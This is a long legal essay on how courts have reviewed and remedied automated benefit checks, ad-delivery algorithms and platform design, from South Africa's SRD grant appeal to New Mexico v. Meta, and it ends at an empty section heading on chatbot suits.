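1. The person applies on a website, declares that they have too little to live on and answers questions about how they support themselves.
2. The agency looks for the person in government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. An entry that suggests income or other support can lead to a refusal.
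3. The person's bank checks how much money came into their account that month. More than R624 means a refusal.
4. If the databases and the bank disagree, the bank's answer prevails.
5. Anyone refused can appeal online within 90 days, but cannot submit evidence that was missing from the original application.

The agency repeats the bank check every month. Commercial banks do this work under contract, according to documents described by May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*. The checks are simple comparisons that need no machine learning, and a judge can understand them without an expert.

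Much of the dispute concerned what counts as income. The agency counted every deposit, whatever it was for. If a woman's brother sent her R800 to buy school shoes for his son, her bank would report the deposit and she would lose that month's grant, although she could not spend the money on herself.

The government defended its approach as suitable for short-term relief. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the Treasury's appeal papers defined income as "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive". Someone who received a gift of R1,000 would therefore fail the test that month and could pass it the next. This rule is coherent for an emergency payment, but it does not justify refusing the woman with the school shoes, because the bank check cannot distinguish her deposit from a gift.

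### Which figures the court could rely on

The case produced several striking numbers, and they do not all have the same standing.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The government databases are out of date | Both sides | Agreed, and the judge relied on it |
| 10–15% of approved applicants go unpaid each month | Both sides | Agreed, and the judge relied on it |
| Over 18.3 million people are poor enough to qualify, but the budget covers 10.5 million | Government estimates | Accepted by the judge; the Treasury denies that it had to budget for them all |
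| 35% of eligible people are wrongly refused, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million | A 2021 report that the claimants cited | Claim |
| Database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants | The claimants' lawyer, on appeal | Claim |
| 99% of about a million appeals a month fail | The claimants' lawyer, on appeal | Claim |

A university research unit and a Treasury team inferred the 35 percent figure from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and from how often people move in and out of work. They did not check a sample of refusals by hand, and they wrote before the 2022 rules took effect. The estimate is good evidence that the databases caused many mistakes, but weak evidence of how many.

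The last two claims in the table come from Roberts (2026), *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Jason Brickhill, the claimants' lawyer, called the 99 percent failure rate of appeals "a massive red flag". Nearly all appeals would fail if nearly all the refusals were right, but most would also fail if the refusals were wrong, because the tribunal was looking again at the same data and could not consider new evidence. The failure rate is therefore better evidence of a defective appeal process than of a high error rate in the refusals.

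Judge Twala did not need a precise error rate. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits. Some described losing the grant because their names were in an outdated database, and the judge noted that this evidence was "uncontroverted" (paragraph 125). South African judges deciding a case on written statements normally accept the defendant's version of disputed facts, so the agency gave up a considerable advantage by not answering, although it could have looked up these applicants' files.

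The judgment does not estimate how many people the checks stopped from taking money they were not entitled to. The Treasury argued that the bank check caught illegitimate claims but gave the court no count of them. Without that number, nobody could compare the harm the check did with the money it saved.

### What Twala found unreasonable

The judge found the online application the easiest issue to decide. The government said that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or, in a rural area, their chief. Twala replied that some people could not use a computer and others had poor network coverage (paragraph 97). Applicants for other grants could go to the agency's offices, and the agency was already testing an alternative to the website, so he saw no good reason to deny these applicants the same help. His reasoning is close to the criterion in *Grootboom* that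 a programme must not leave out a significant part of society.

The agency had argued that people should keep their own details in the databases up to date. He called this absurd because the databases belong to the government (paragraph 124). He found it incomprehensible that officials kept using data they knew to be wrong.

The judge rejected the check on applicants' bank accounts because it did not distinguish between reasons for a deposit. Some families share an account, and some applicants have none. The agency itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports (paragraph 132). As in the nevirapine case, the court tested the government's claims against its own documents, without examining any software.

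Twala also held that officials had an "ulterior purpose" in using the checks, which was to save money by keeping eligible people out. The claimants repeated this accusation in their reply to the appeal, according to allAfrica. This finding is the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Officials who know that a check makes mistakes may keep it because they think the alternatives are worse, and Twala mostly inferred the motive from the checks' effect on spending. He did not need to infer a motive, since a programme can be unreasonable even if everyone running it means well. He also used "irrational", "unfair" and "unreasonable" almost interchangeably, although the Constitutional Court treats rationality as an easier test to pass, so the appeal judges may have to work out which standard each rule failed.

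The government lost on the amount of the grant partly because it had explained so little. It said that an increase was unaffordable and then, in 2024, added R20 a month. It never told the court where the money had come from or how it had chosen R20 (paragraphs 146 and 148). However, the judge refused the claimants' request to strike out the questions about gifts and other support, because he thought these were a legitimate way to find out whether someone had an income.

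### The order

Twala's order ranges from a declaration of breach to specified replacements.

| Form of order | What Twala ordered |
|---|---|
| Declaration | The agency breaks the law when it pays approved applicants late or not at all |
| Plan | Within four months, the agency must deliver a plan to end late payments, and the minister must deliver one to raise the grant and the income limit over time |
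| Removal | The database checks, the bank check, the R624 limit and the R370 amount are invalid, and so is a rule that lets payments stop when the year's budget runs out |
| Replacement | People may apply at the agency's offices and submit new evidence on appeal; "income" and "financial support" cover only regular money |

The claimants may return to court if they are dissatisfied with how the agency or the minister carries out the plans. Supervision is light, with no progress reports or monitor, and the plans can take effect without court approval.

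The definitions of income matter more than the replacements, although the replacements look more intrusive because the judge edited the regulations himself. The definitions determine who qualifies, and the Treasury said they could cost up to R60 billion a year. In the replacements, the judge added seven words to let people apply in person, but the agency can still choose its opening hours, staff and forms. He also deleted the word "not" to let people submit new evidence on appeal, and the government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

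It is harder to say whether Twala dictated design by striking down the two checks without naming a substitute. He left the minister free to write new ones. Until she does, the remaining regulations provide only for the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, so the agency would have to take people largely at their word. Twala had accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards (paragraph 93), but he did not suspend the ruling to give the minister time to write them. Removing the restriction on nevirapine did not leave a similar gap, because doctors were ready to decide which patients should have it.

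The order may also go further than the judge's reasons. He objected to outdated data and to a bank check that treated a loan like a salary. Yet he declared the regulation invalid to the extent that it provides for checks against databases, which could rule out accurate checks too. An order forbidding the agency to refuse anyone on the basis of a match alone would have dealt with the errors he found. The agency could then have asked the applicant about a suspicious deposit.

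The claimants had offered a more cautious alternative for the bank check (paragraph 8.9). Under it, the court would have declared the check unlawful because of four named faults, such as counting money twice when it moved between members of a household. The agency would have had six months to report on affidavit how it was correcting the faults, and the claimants would have had 15 days to respond. Meanwhile, the agency would have had to disregard the check's results.

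That alternative would have been just as disruptive at first, but it would have shown the agency how to get the check back. It would also have been harder for the court, because a judge would eventually have had to decide whether the repaired check was good enough, and might have needed a panel like the one in *Black Sash* to do so. Striking down a system can therefore appeal to a judge who wants to stay out of technical questions, even though it leaves the agency with less of its original design.

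### The government's case

The government's lawyers answered these findings at the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, for the department and the agency, said about 15 million people were on the system, including many who did not qualify. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, he argued that handling each case by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their records corrected. The grant is awarded month by month, so the checks have to be fast.

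Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, said any reasonable system that pays out public money needs safeguards against fraud, and that a system handling millions of applications will never be perfect. GroundUp reports that the government warned in its written papers that if it lost, the bank and database checks would end immediately and the risk of fraud would be high. The government asked the court to suspend any declaration of invalidity for at least 12 months.

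The grant cost R35.2 billion in the year to March 2025. The Treasury estimated that paying it to 16.8 million people would cost R70.6 billion a year, and that paying an inflation-adjusted amount to 18 million people would cost R93.5 billion. Its highest estimate was R139 billion, which assumed larger increases in the grant and the income limit, though Roberts gives the upper figure at the hearing as R109 billion. The R70.6 billion estimate appears to be slightly too low, because it equals 12 monthly payments of the old R350 to 16.8 million people. At R370, the total would be about R74.6 billion.

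The state already spent about R250 billion a year on grants and was borrowing heavily. Marcus had told the High Court that a duty to raise this grant with inflation would affect all seven social grants, "and that money has to come from somewhere" (Broughton, 2024, *Treasury defends SRD grant regulations*). On appeal, he said the two sides disagreed about how to realise social rights and which branch of government should decide. The Treasury hoped to reduce poverty through economic growth and jobs. In his view, Twala had not properly weighed the Treasury's evidence and had told the government how to spend its money.

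The separation-of-powers argument is strongest against the parts of the order on the grant amount (R370) and the income limit (R624). Twala said he would not tell the executive what to pay, but he declared both figures invalid without deciding what would be enough. He also called the Treasury's estimates speculative, although a court that finds an estimate unconvincing can ask for more information, as the Constitutional Court did in *Khosa*.

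The same argument is much weaker against in-person applications, because most of the R139 billion is unrelated to where people apply. The department said that its opponents' reliance on complaints posted on X proved that the people concerned could get online. But people who cannot get online do not post on X, so the complaints could not show how many people lacked access.

The appeal judges also seemed doubtful. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at the agency's offices. The government replied that it now had self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill said the kiosks were only a trial at some offices. He added that the order would give new applicants another way to apply without making the agency abandon its website.

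On money, Brickhill pointed out that the department itself had proposed raising the grant to between R430 and R663 in 2023, and that the Treasury had calculated the cost. The R20 increase cost about R2 billion a year for 8.5 million people, less than 1 percent of spending on grants. His best argument was that a government short of money should change the eligibility rules openly. Parliament and voters can see and object to a lower income limit, but they are much less likely to notice savings from database errors.

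### What happens during the appeal

On 18 March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal. The claimants wanted him to limit the appeal to parts of his order, but he thought a single appeal against all of it would be quicker, and that a case affecting so many poor people deserved a higher court's attention. On 25 April, he reworded the permission because the appeal court's registrar had asked for a clearer version. The change did not affect his January order.

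The January order has had no legal force in the meantime. Under section 18 of the Superior Courts Act, an application for permission to appeal suspends a court's order, normally until the appeal is over. In *Minister of Finance v Sakeliga NPC*, a case about government purchasing, the Constitutional Court explained that a 12-month deadline had stopped running on its 21st day and resumed only when the appeal failed (Madlanga, 2022). The four months for the two plans must also have stopped, with more than two months left, so the government is not in contempt for failing to produce them.

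A court can enforce an order during an appeal only in exceptional circumstances. The winning side must prove that it will suffer irreparable harm if the order is not enforced, and that the other side will not suffer irreparable harm if it is. People who go hungry could easily prove their own harm. Proving that the state would not be irreparably harmed would be difficult for the bank check, because the state could probably not recover grants that people had already spent on food. It might be easier for in-person applications.

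The claimants describe the delay as a refusal by the government to comply. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) also says that the Treasury has pressed the agency to extend the same checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. The agency may lawfully do this while the order is suspended, but it would be taking a risk, because one court has already found the method unreasonable.

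Delay is expensive for people the system wrongly refuses. Someone refused every month from the judgment until late November 2026 would have lost 22 payments, or R8,140, and Twala's order does not provide for back pay. The uncertainty has also held up a permanent replacement for the grant. Damons reports that the department's policy on basic income support was ready for the cabinet, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the appeal judgment. The government extended the existing grant to March 2028, so if it wins the appeal, the challenged checks could last at least that long.

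### Care budgets, care hours and Medicaid

Courts elsewhere have ruled against benefits software without relying on a constitutional right to social security. In the United States, once a law entitles someone to a benefit, the Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the state from taking it away without a fair procedure. Three of the best-known cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

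*K.W. v. Armstrong* began in 2012, after Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. A formula set each person's budget, and the state at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. When the claimants' experts were able to examine the formula, they found that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the records they had collected and built it on the small, unreliable set that remained. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the state had violated due process because the formula produced arbitrary results and the state's notices and appeals were inadequate.

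The judge approved the parties' settlement in January 2017. Idaho promised to develop a new method with advice from people who used the services, explain its decisions better and protect existing budgets in the meantime. The state consulted widely and hired researchers, but developing the method took years longer than planned.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. From 2016 the state used a formula that sorted people into groups and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost 20 or more hours a week. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula because officials had probably broken the state's rulemaking law by not saying in their public notice that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment.

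A trial judge made the ban permanent in May 2018. The department tried to reinstate the formula through an emergency rule, which the judge treated as defiance of his order. In 2019 the department moved to a different way to assess needs and set hours. The ruling stopped the cuts quickly, but its legal ground was narrow, because a state that loses for lack of proper notice can give that notice and adopt the same formula again.

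*A.M.C. v. Smith* concerned a system that Tennessee uses to decide who is eligible for Medicaid. Contractors led by Deloitte built it for more than $400 million. It sometimes loaded the wrong data, put people in the wrong household or failed to consider all the categories under which they might qualify. In August 2024, after a trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. He held that the state had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and the law against disability discrimination.

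Crenshaw declared the state's practices unlawful and left the details of an injunction for later. By then Tennessee had restored coverage to many of the people who had sued and corrected some of the faults while continuing to use the system. These changes are some evidence that a lawsuit can improve software before a court issues any order, as Johannesburg's water policy improved during *Mazibuko*. They also made the court's job harder, because the state could argue that the problems were in the past.

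### The Dutch fraud scores

The Netherlands used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined government data about residents, usually in poor neighbourhoods, and flagged people for possible investigation. The government refused to publish the risk model or the indicators, arguing that fraudsters would use them to avoid detection.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind the fraud-detection system SyRI violated the right to private life in article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants, and residents were not automatically told that the system had flagged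 them. The court declared that the legislation had no binding force, but did not order the state to publish the model or build a better one.

The government fully complied with the judgment by ending its use of SyRI, and it did not appeal. However, parliament later passed a broader law that lets public bodies and companies share data to detect fraud and other crimes, and critics nicknamed it "Super SyRI". The judgment therefore had less effect on data-sharing than the claimants had hoped.

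SyRI only produced a risk score, and an official decided what to do next. The Dutch court held that the score could significantly affect someone's private life, even though it had no direct legal consequence. A South African court could take a similar view of an agency's internal risk score, since an official who relies on it has to justify it.

### Errors, reasons and appeals

These courts mostly examined the mistakes people had suffered, the reasons they received and their chances of correcting the result, and none had to rewrite a program. All three issues have close equivalents in ordinary administrative law, so a judge can apply familiar tests even to a new kind of system.

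Errors are the most persuasive evidence, but the agency usually holds the data needed to count them. A court could order it to pick 1,000 refusals at random and have independent caseworkers check each by hand. If they found 350 mistakes, the true error rate among refusals would almost certainly be between 32 and 38 percent. Such a check would have settled much of the argument about the South African figures within a few weeks, at little cost. The judge would still have to decide how many mistakes are too many, which depends on what happens to the people refused and how quickly they can get help.

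A reason has to be useful as well as accurate. "Income detected in bank account" may be true, but it doesn't tell the woman with the school shoes which deposit caused the refusal. According to Roberts, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that joined the South African appeal to assist the court, argued that automated decisions need "individualised, intelligible reasons". Gaertner reports in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* that the Center also relied on foreign cases in which automated decisions had harmed poor people. The government says that applicants already receive reasons. Twala's order does not mention reasons, so the appeal judges could add a requirement to give them without changing how the software works.

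An appeal corrects errors only if the person deciding it has information that the software did not have. Twala's order lets people submit a bank statement and a letter from a relative, which is therefore one of its most valuable parts. But many people never appeal, and those who do may wait months without money for food, so a good appeal process does not make an agency's system reasonable if the agency refuses a third of eligible people by mistake.

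Some faults can be diagnosed only by looking inside the system. In the Arkansas litigation, the software had ignored problems related to diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, reducing the care hours of hundreds of people. Their lawyers could see that the hours were too low, but they needed technical evidence to find out why. Small biases are even harder to detect from complaints. If a system wrongly refuses 6 percent of men and 9 percent of women, a woman cannot tell from her own refusal that the system is biased, and a court will learn of the difference only if someone has access to the records and tests them.

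## Court orders against technology companies

The duties that South African courts enforced in the housing, medicine and welfare cases bind the state, but companies build most AI systems. Several kinds of law could bind a company instead:

- Negligence: a company must take reasonable care, but the usual remedy is money after an injury.
- Product liability: a company pays for injuries caused by a defective product. In many American states, claimants must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so they have to bring the judge a specific design to consider.
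- Consumer protection: a company may not treat customers unfairly or deceive them. State attorneys general enforce these laws and can ask for an injunction.
- Discrimination law: companies may not discriminate in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. Differences between groups can often be measured, which makes numerical targets possible.
- Specific statutes: for example, a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

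Claimants often combine these laws. According to PPC Land, Florida's suit against OpenAI also includes a strict liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness.

South Africa's Constitution sometimes binds private parties directly. In *Juma Musjid* (2011), a private trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust had no duty to provide schooling but had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to a basic education. In *Daniels v Scribante* (2017), the Court let a farm resident improve her house against the owner's wishes, and the main judgment accepted that private people can sometimes have positive duties too. A company whose identity-checking software locks people out of their welfare grants might breach a duty like the one in *Juma Musjid*. A general duty to run a reasonable AI safety programme would go much further than either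 case.

### Standing, speech and immunity

In American federal courts, a person who wants an injunction must show that the defendant is likely to injure them in the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Adolph Lyons, whom police had put in a chokehold after stopping his car, could not get an order restricting chokeholds because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again. Someone who has stopped using a harmful chatbot has a similar problem. State attorneys general mostly avoid it because statutes authorize them to sue on the public's behalf.

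The First Amendment's free-speech guarantee also limits what a judge can order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform can be expressing itself when it chooses which posts to show and in what order. The law on chatbots is less settled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, writing that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

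A constitutional defence can also delay an order that does not concern a product's design. A Washington state court ordered Meta to comply fully with a law on disclosing political advertisements. Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that a judge put the order on hold while the company asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the law.

Online platforms have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. When New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children, the state's Department of Justice says it deliberately challenged how the company designed and maintained its products, rather than suing it as a publisher. The judge accepted the distinction. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to immunity because its own system generates the text.

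### The Meta housing settlement

The closest working example of a structural injunction for an algorithm is a settlement about housing advertisements. The US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022, and a federal court in New York approved the settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The Act forbids housing discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics.

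When the Justice Department announced the case, it accused Meta of encouraging advertisers to use these characteristics to choose who could see a housing advertisement. It also challenged how Meta's algorithms then selected who saw the advertisement from the audience the advertiser had chosen. If a landlord asks Meta to show an advertisement to all adults within 15 miles of a city, the algorithms predict which of them are most likely to respond and show it mainly to those people. The audience can therefore be disproportionately white or male even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

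Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to stop using, for housing ads, a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics, and it paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. To address the delivery problem, Meta had to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System, by December 2022. If the government thought the system inadequate, it could end the settlement and return to court.

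Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them, by sex and estimated race, with everyone who was eligible to see it. It then adjusts the advertisement's value in the automated auctions that determine which advertisements each user sees, and repeats the comparison while the advertisement runs. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and the areas where people live, and adds random noise to protect their privacy.

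#### How the target works

The parties called the gap between the two audiences the variance and agreed on a formula for it. Each audience is measured in "impressions", the number of times users see or could have seen an advertisement. The formula adds up the differences between each group's share of one audience and its share of the other, then divides the total by two.

Take an advertisement for a flat:

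| Estimated race or ethnicity | Share of eligible audience | Share of actual audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 |
| African American | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 |

The differences add up to 16, so the variance is 8 percent. This advertisement is within the 10 percent limit but not the 5 percent limit. Meta had to keep only a certain share of advertisements within each limit. The required share, known as coverage, rose in three stages during 2023.

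Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for advertisements that ended between May and August 2024. These are the figures for advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Variance | Required by April 2023 | Required from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
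| Race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met all four targets by 3.5 to 8 percentage points. It also met a stricter set of targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The comfortable margins may mean that the system worked well or that the negotiated targets were fairly easy.

One weakness is that the targets put no limit on how far an advertisement's racial variance could rise above 10 percent, and about 16 percent of the advertisements were above that level. The formula can also miss the exclusion of a small group. If African Americans make up 5 percent of the eligible audience for an advertisement and none of them see it, while white users take their place, the variance is exactly 5 percent and the advertisement passes the stricter test.

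#### The reviewer

Meta reported its results every four months, and Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked them. Meta had proposed the firm, and the Justice Department had consented. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each advertisement from totals that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

A matching calculation proves little if the data are wrong, so Guidehouse also tested how Meta produced the data. Because it lacked records of individual users' impressions, it created 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary advertisements. Both companies ran parts of the calculation on these and compared the results. In the tests, coverage was sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice of 50 percent because it was consistent with the research literature and regulators' practice.

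Guidehouse also calculated coverage as if every advertisement with doubtful data had failed. Coverage for race at the 10 percent limit would have fallen from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target. Guidehouse checked the agreed measure carefully, but its job did not include asking whether that was the right measure or whether more people from the disadvantaged groups found homes.

Supervision had a fixed end date. The U.S. government told the judge, in a letter on behalf of both sides, that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026 because the parties had agreed on the targets. In American school cases, by contrast, a district has to persuade a judge to release it. A fixed date gives a company certainty, but the duty to meet the targets ends then even if the gap might widen again. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the government would have to bring a new case to enforce it.

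The judge did not have to understand the auction algorithm. The government and Meta defined the required result, Meta designed the system, and a specialist firm checked the calculations. This worked partly because the Act already listed the protected characteristics and both sides could measure the gap. To enforce a duty to make a chatbot "safe for children", a court would first need a comparable measure, and the parties might never agree on one.

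### Technical committees in competition cases

Competition courts have given outside experts much deeper access to a company's technology. In 2001 an appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The settlement that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved in November 2002 required Microsoft to disclose the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with servers, so that rivals could make servers that worked equally well with Windows.

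Because a judge could not easily tell whether thousands of pages of technical documents were complete, the settlement created a committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had offices at Microsoft, its own staff, and access to source code, documents and employees, all at the company's expense.

The committee could investigate complaints and propose solutions, but it could not order Microsoft to do anything. It reported to the government's lawyers. Its members could not testify in court, and the government could not use their findings as evidence to enforce the settlement. These restrictions probably made Microsoft more willing to show them its code. But if the company had disputed a violation the committee had found, the government would have had to prove it with other evidence.

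The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build software from them, and found many errors and omissions. Microsoft had to rewrite much of the material. The judge extended supervision several times, so a settlement meant to last five years lasted eight and a half, ending in May 2011. The experts' access let them see that the work was unfinished, but Microsoft was still slow to finish it.

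Judge Amit Mehta used a similar committee for Google's search engine. In 2024 he held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ruled that it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Sharing the data could expose users' private searches, so the committee, made up of experts in subjects such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data privacy, would help design safeguards and monitor compliance. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

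Unlike these committees, the expert panel in *Black Sash* reported to the Court itself. The Microsoft model would let specialists inspect an AI company's code and test results without publishing its trade secrets. But compliance would be harder to check, because no single test can establish that a chatbot will behave safely with millions of different users, whereas Microsoft's experts could check a protocol by building a program that used it.

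### Apple's response to a broad order

Apple used to prevent app developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay outside its App Store, where it generally took a 30 percent commission. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued in 2020. The next year Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal competition claims but held that Apple's restriction was unfair under California law. She ordered Apple to stop barring developers from using buttons, links and other messages to direct customers to other ways of paying. The order was short and did not mention commissions.

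The injunction against Apple took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then allowed links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases that customers made within seven days of following one. On a $10 subscription, Apple took $3 if the customer bought it in the app and $2.70 if the customer bought it through a link. A developer who paid a card processor 3.5 percent on the link purchase lost another 35 cents, so using the link cost the developer five cents more. Apple also restricted the design of the links and showed customers a full-screen warning when they followed one. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

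In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. She concluded from internal documents that the company knew what the order was meant to achieve and chose the fee and warning to prevent it. She also found that a finance executive had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case.

Her new order was much more detailed. It banned any commission on purchases outside the app, stopped Apple from restricting the style or position of links, and limited the warning to a neutral message. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but sent the commission ban back for reconsideration, because it thought a complete ban punished Apple instead of making it comply.

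The case followed the same course as the Arkansas prison litigation, in which a broad order led to evasion and then to detailed rules. Apple had the staff and competence to comply, so its response is good evidence that a capable company can obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. Gonzalez Rogers might have learned of the 27 percent fee before it took effect if the original order had required Apple to file its plan for comment. An AI company told to "allow" independent testing could likewise impose fees and conditions that no tester would accept.

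### New Mexico v. Meta

The most detailed recent ruling on a platform's design came from a state court in Santa Fe. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children and harm to teenagers' mental health on its platforms. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a three-week trial without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and how it should remedy it.

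Judge Biedscheid ruled for the state on 6 August in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). His order was shaped by an analogy from Meta's lawyers, who compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air and argued that a court may make the factory stop polluting but may not demolish it or interfere with what it produces. Biedscheid agreed, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution (paragraphs 80 and 81).

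The judge relied heavily on Meta's own documents, much as the judges in the nevirapine case used the government's. A 2020 presentation described how teenagers' immature brains made them vulnerable to rewards and novelty. In a 2019 test, the company found that 26 percent of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The judge could see from this result, without needing to understand the recommendation software, that it was connecting dangerous adults with children.

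The evidence on mental health was harder to assess. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that 21 percent of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts said that the research did not firmly establish causation. Judge Biedscheid preferred the state's witnesses because they considered the evidence as a whole (paragraph 78). Ward's estimate used a 2023 survey, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Ward also relied on studies with stronger designs. His estimate covered social media in general, and Biedscheid reduced the award because other companies shared the blame.

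#### What the judge ordered and refused

Meta must pay $567 million over and above the jury's penalty, mostly for treatment. The state had wanted a 15-year programme, but the judge limited it to five. Meta must also change how its platforms work for New Mexico users under 18:

- It may not recommend their accounts to adults, or let adults they are not connected with message them.
- It must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of "likes" unless a parent agrees to show them.
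- It must limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day.
- It must show them regular information about risks and safety tools, which the state can edit.

The state proposed the time limit, and KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) describes the state's proposals. Meta proposed many of the other measures. The judge called the company's plan for finding underage users "far from ideal or sufficient" but adopted it, partly because a federal privacy law restricts the data companies can collect from children under 13 (paragraphs 135 and 142).

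He refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms. He wrote that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational" and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 (paragraphs 171 and 172). For similar reasons, he did not restrict autoplay or endless scrolling, although he had found that they helped make the platforms hard to resist. Section 230 had not prevented the state from winning its case, but it limited the remedies the state could obtain.

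The judge also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. He reasoned that a factory monitor measures known pollutants against known limits, but the monitor the state proposed would also have decided what to measure and what the limits were (paragraph 196). The Meta housing settlement had avoided this problem because the parties agreed on a formula before the reviewer began work. In New Mexico, Meta must instead file public reports twice a year, and the state can ask any agency or outside expert to examine them. The judge may still appoint a monitor or special master if the parties keep returning to court over the same requirement (paragraph 201).

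Some of the judge's own requirements are less precise than he intended. Meta must improve its "rate of detection" of new child abuse images by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. If it detects 60 percent of them now, this could mean reaching either 63 or 65 percent. Meta also cannot know what share it detects without estimating how many images it misses. The order does not specify how to make that estimate, so Meta could report an improvement by changing it.

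The order also requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" under-18s from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with children (paragraph 159). Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that people misused the chatbots, because its lawyers had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around safety tools.

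This order lets Meta choose the method but requires an absolute result, with no acceptable failure rate and no test for measuring one. If a 15-year-old lies about her age and persuades a chatbot to flirt with her, Meta has arguably broken the order, even if its safeguards stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts. A judge would probably hesitate to punish the company for one failure, so how many failures the order permits will remain unclear until someone brings a contempt case. A target like the one for housing advertisements, with regular tests by people posing as teenagers, would be easier to enforce, but it would mean openly tolerating some failures.

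According to PBS News, the changes apply only in New Mexico, Meta has said it will appeal, and the company has no deadline to introduce the new safety features. If Meta provides financial security for the judgment, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

Meta reached a wider settlement after a trial of claims by other states. Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the Apple case, approved it in a final judgment. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* values it at $17.1 billion, and the Daily Journal at up to $16.7 billion. Meta denied liability but agreed to change the settings on teenagers' accounts.

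At that trial, lawyers presented a company slide about government regulations that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The $115,054 penalty in the housing case was trivial for a company this size. A judge has now ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico privacy case, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. If it survives an appeal, a penalty that large could change a company's decision to accept a fine rather than comply.

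### Suits against chatbot companies

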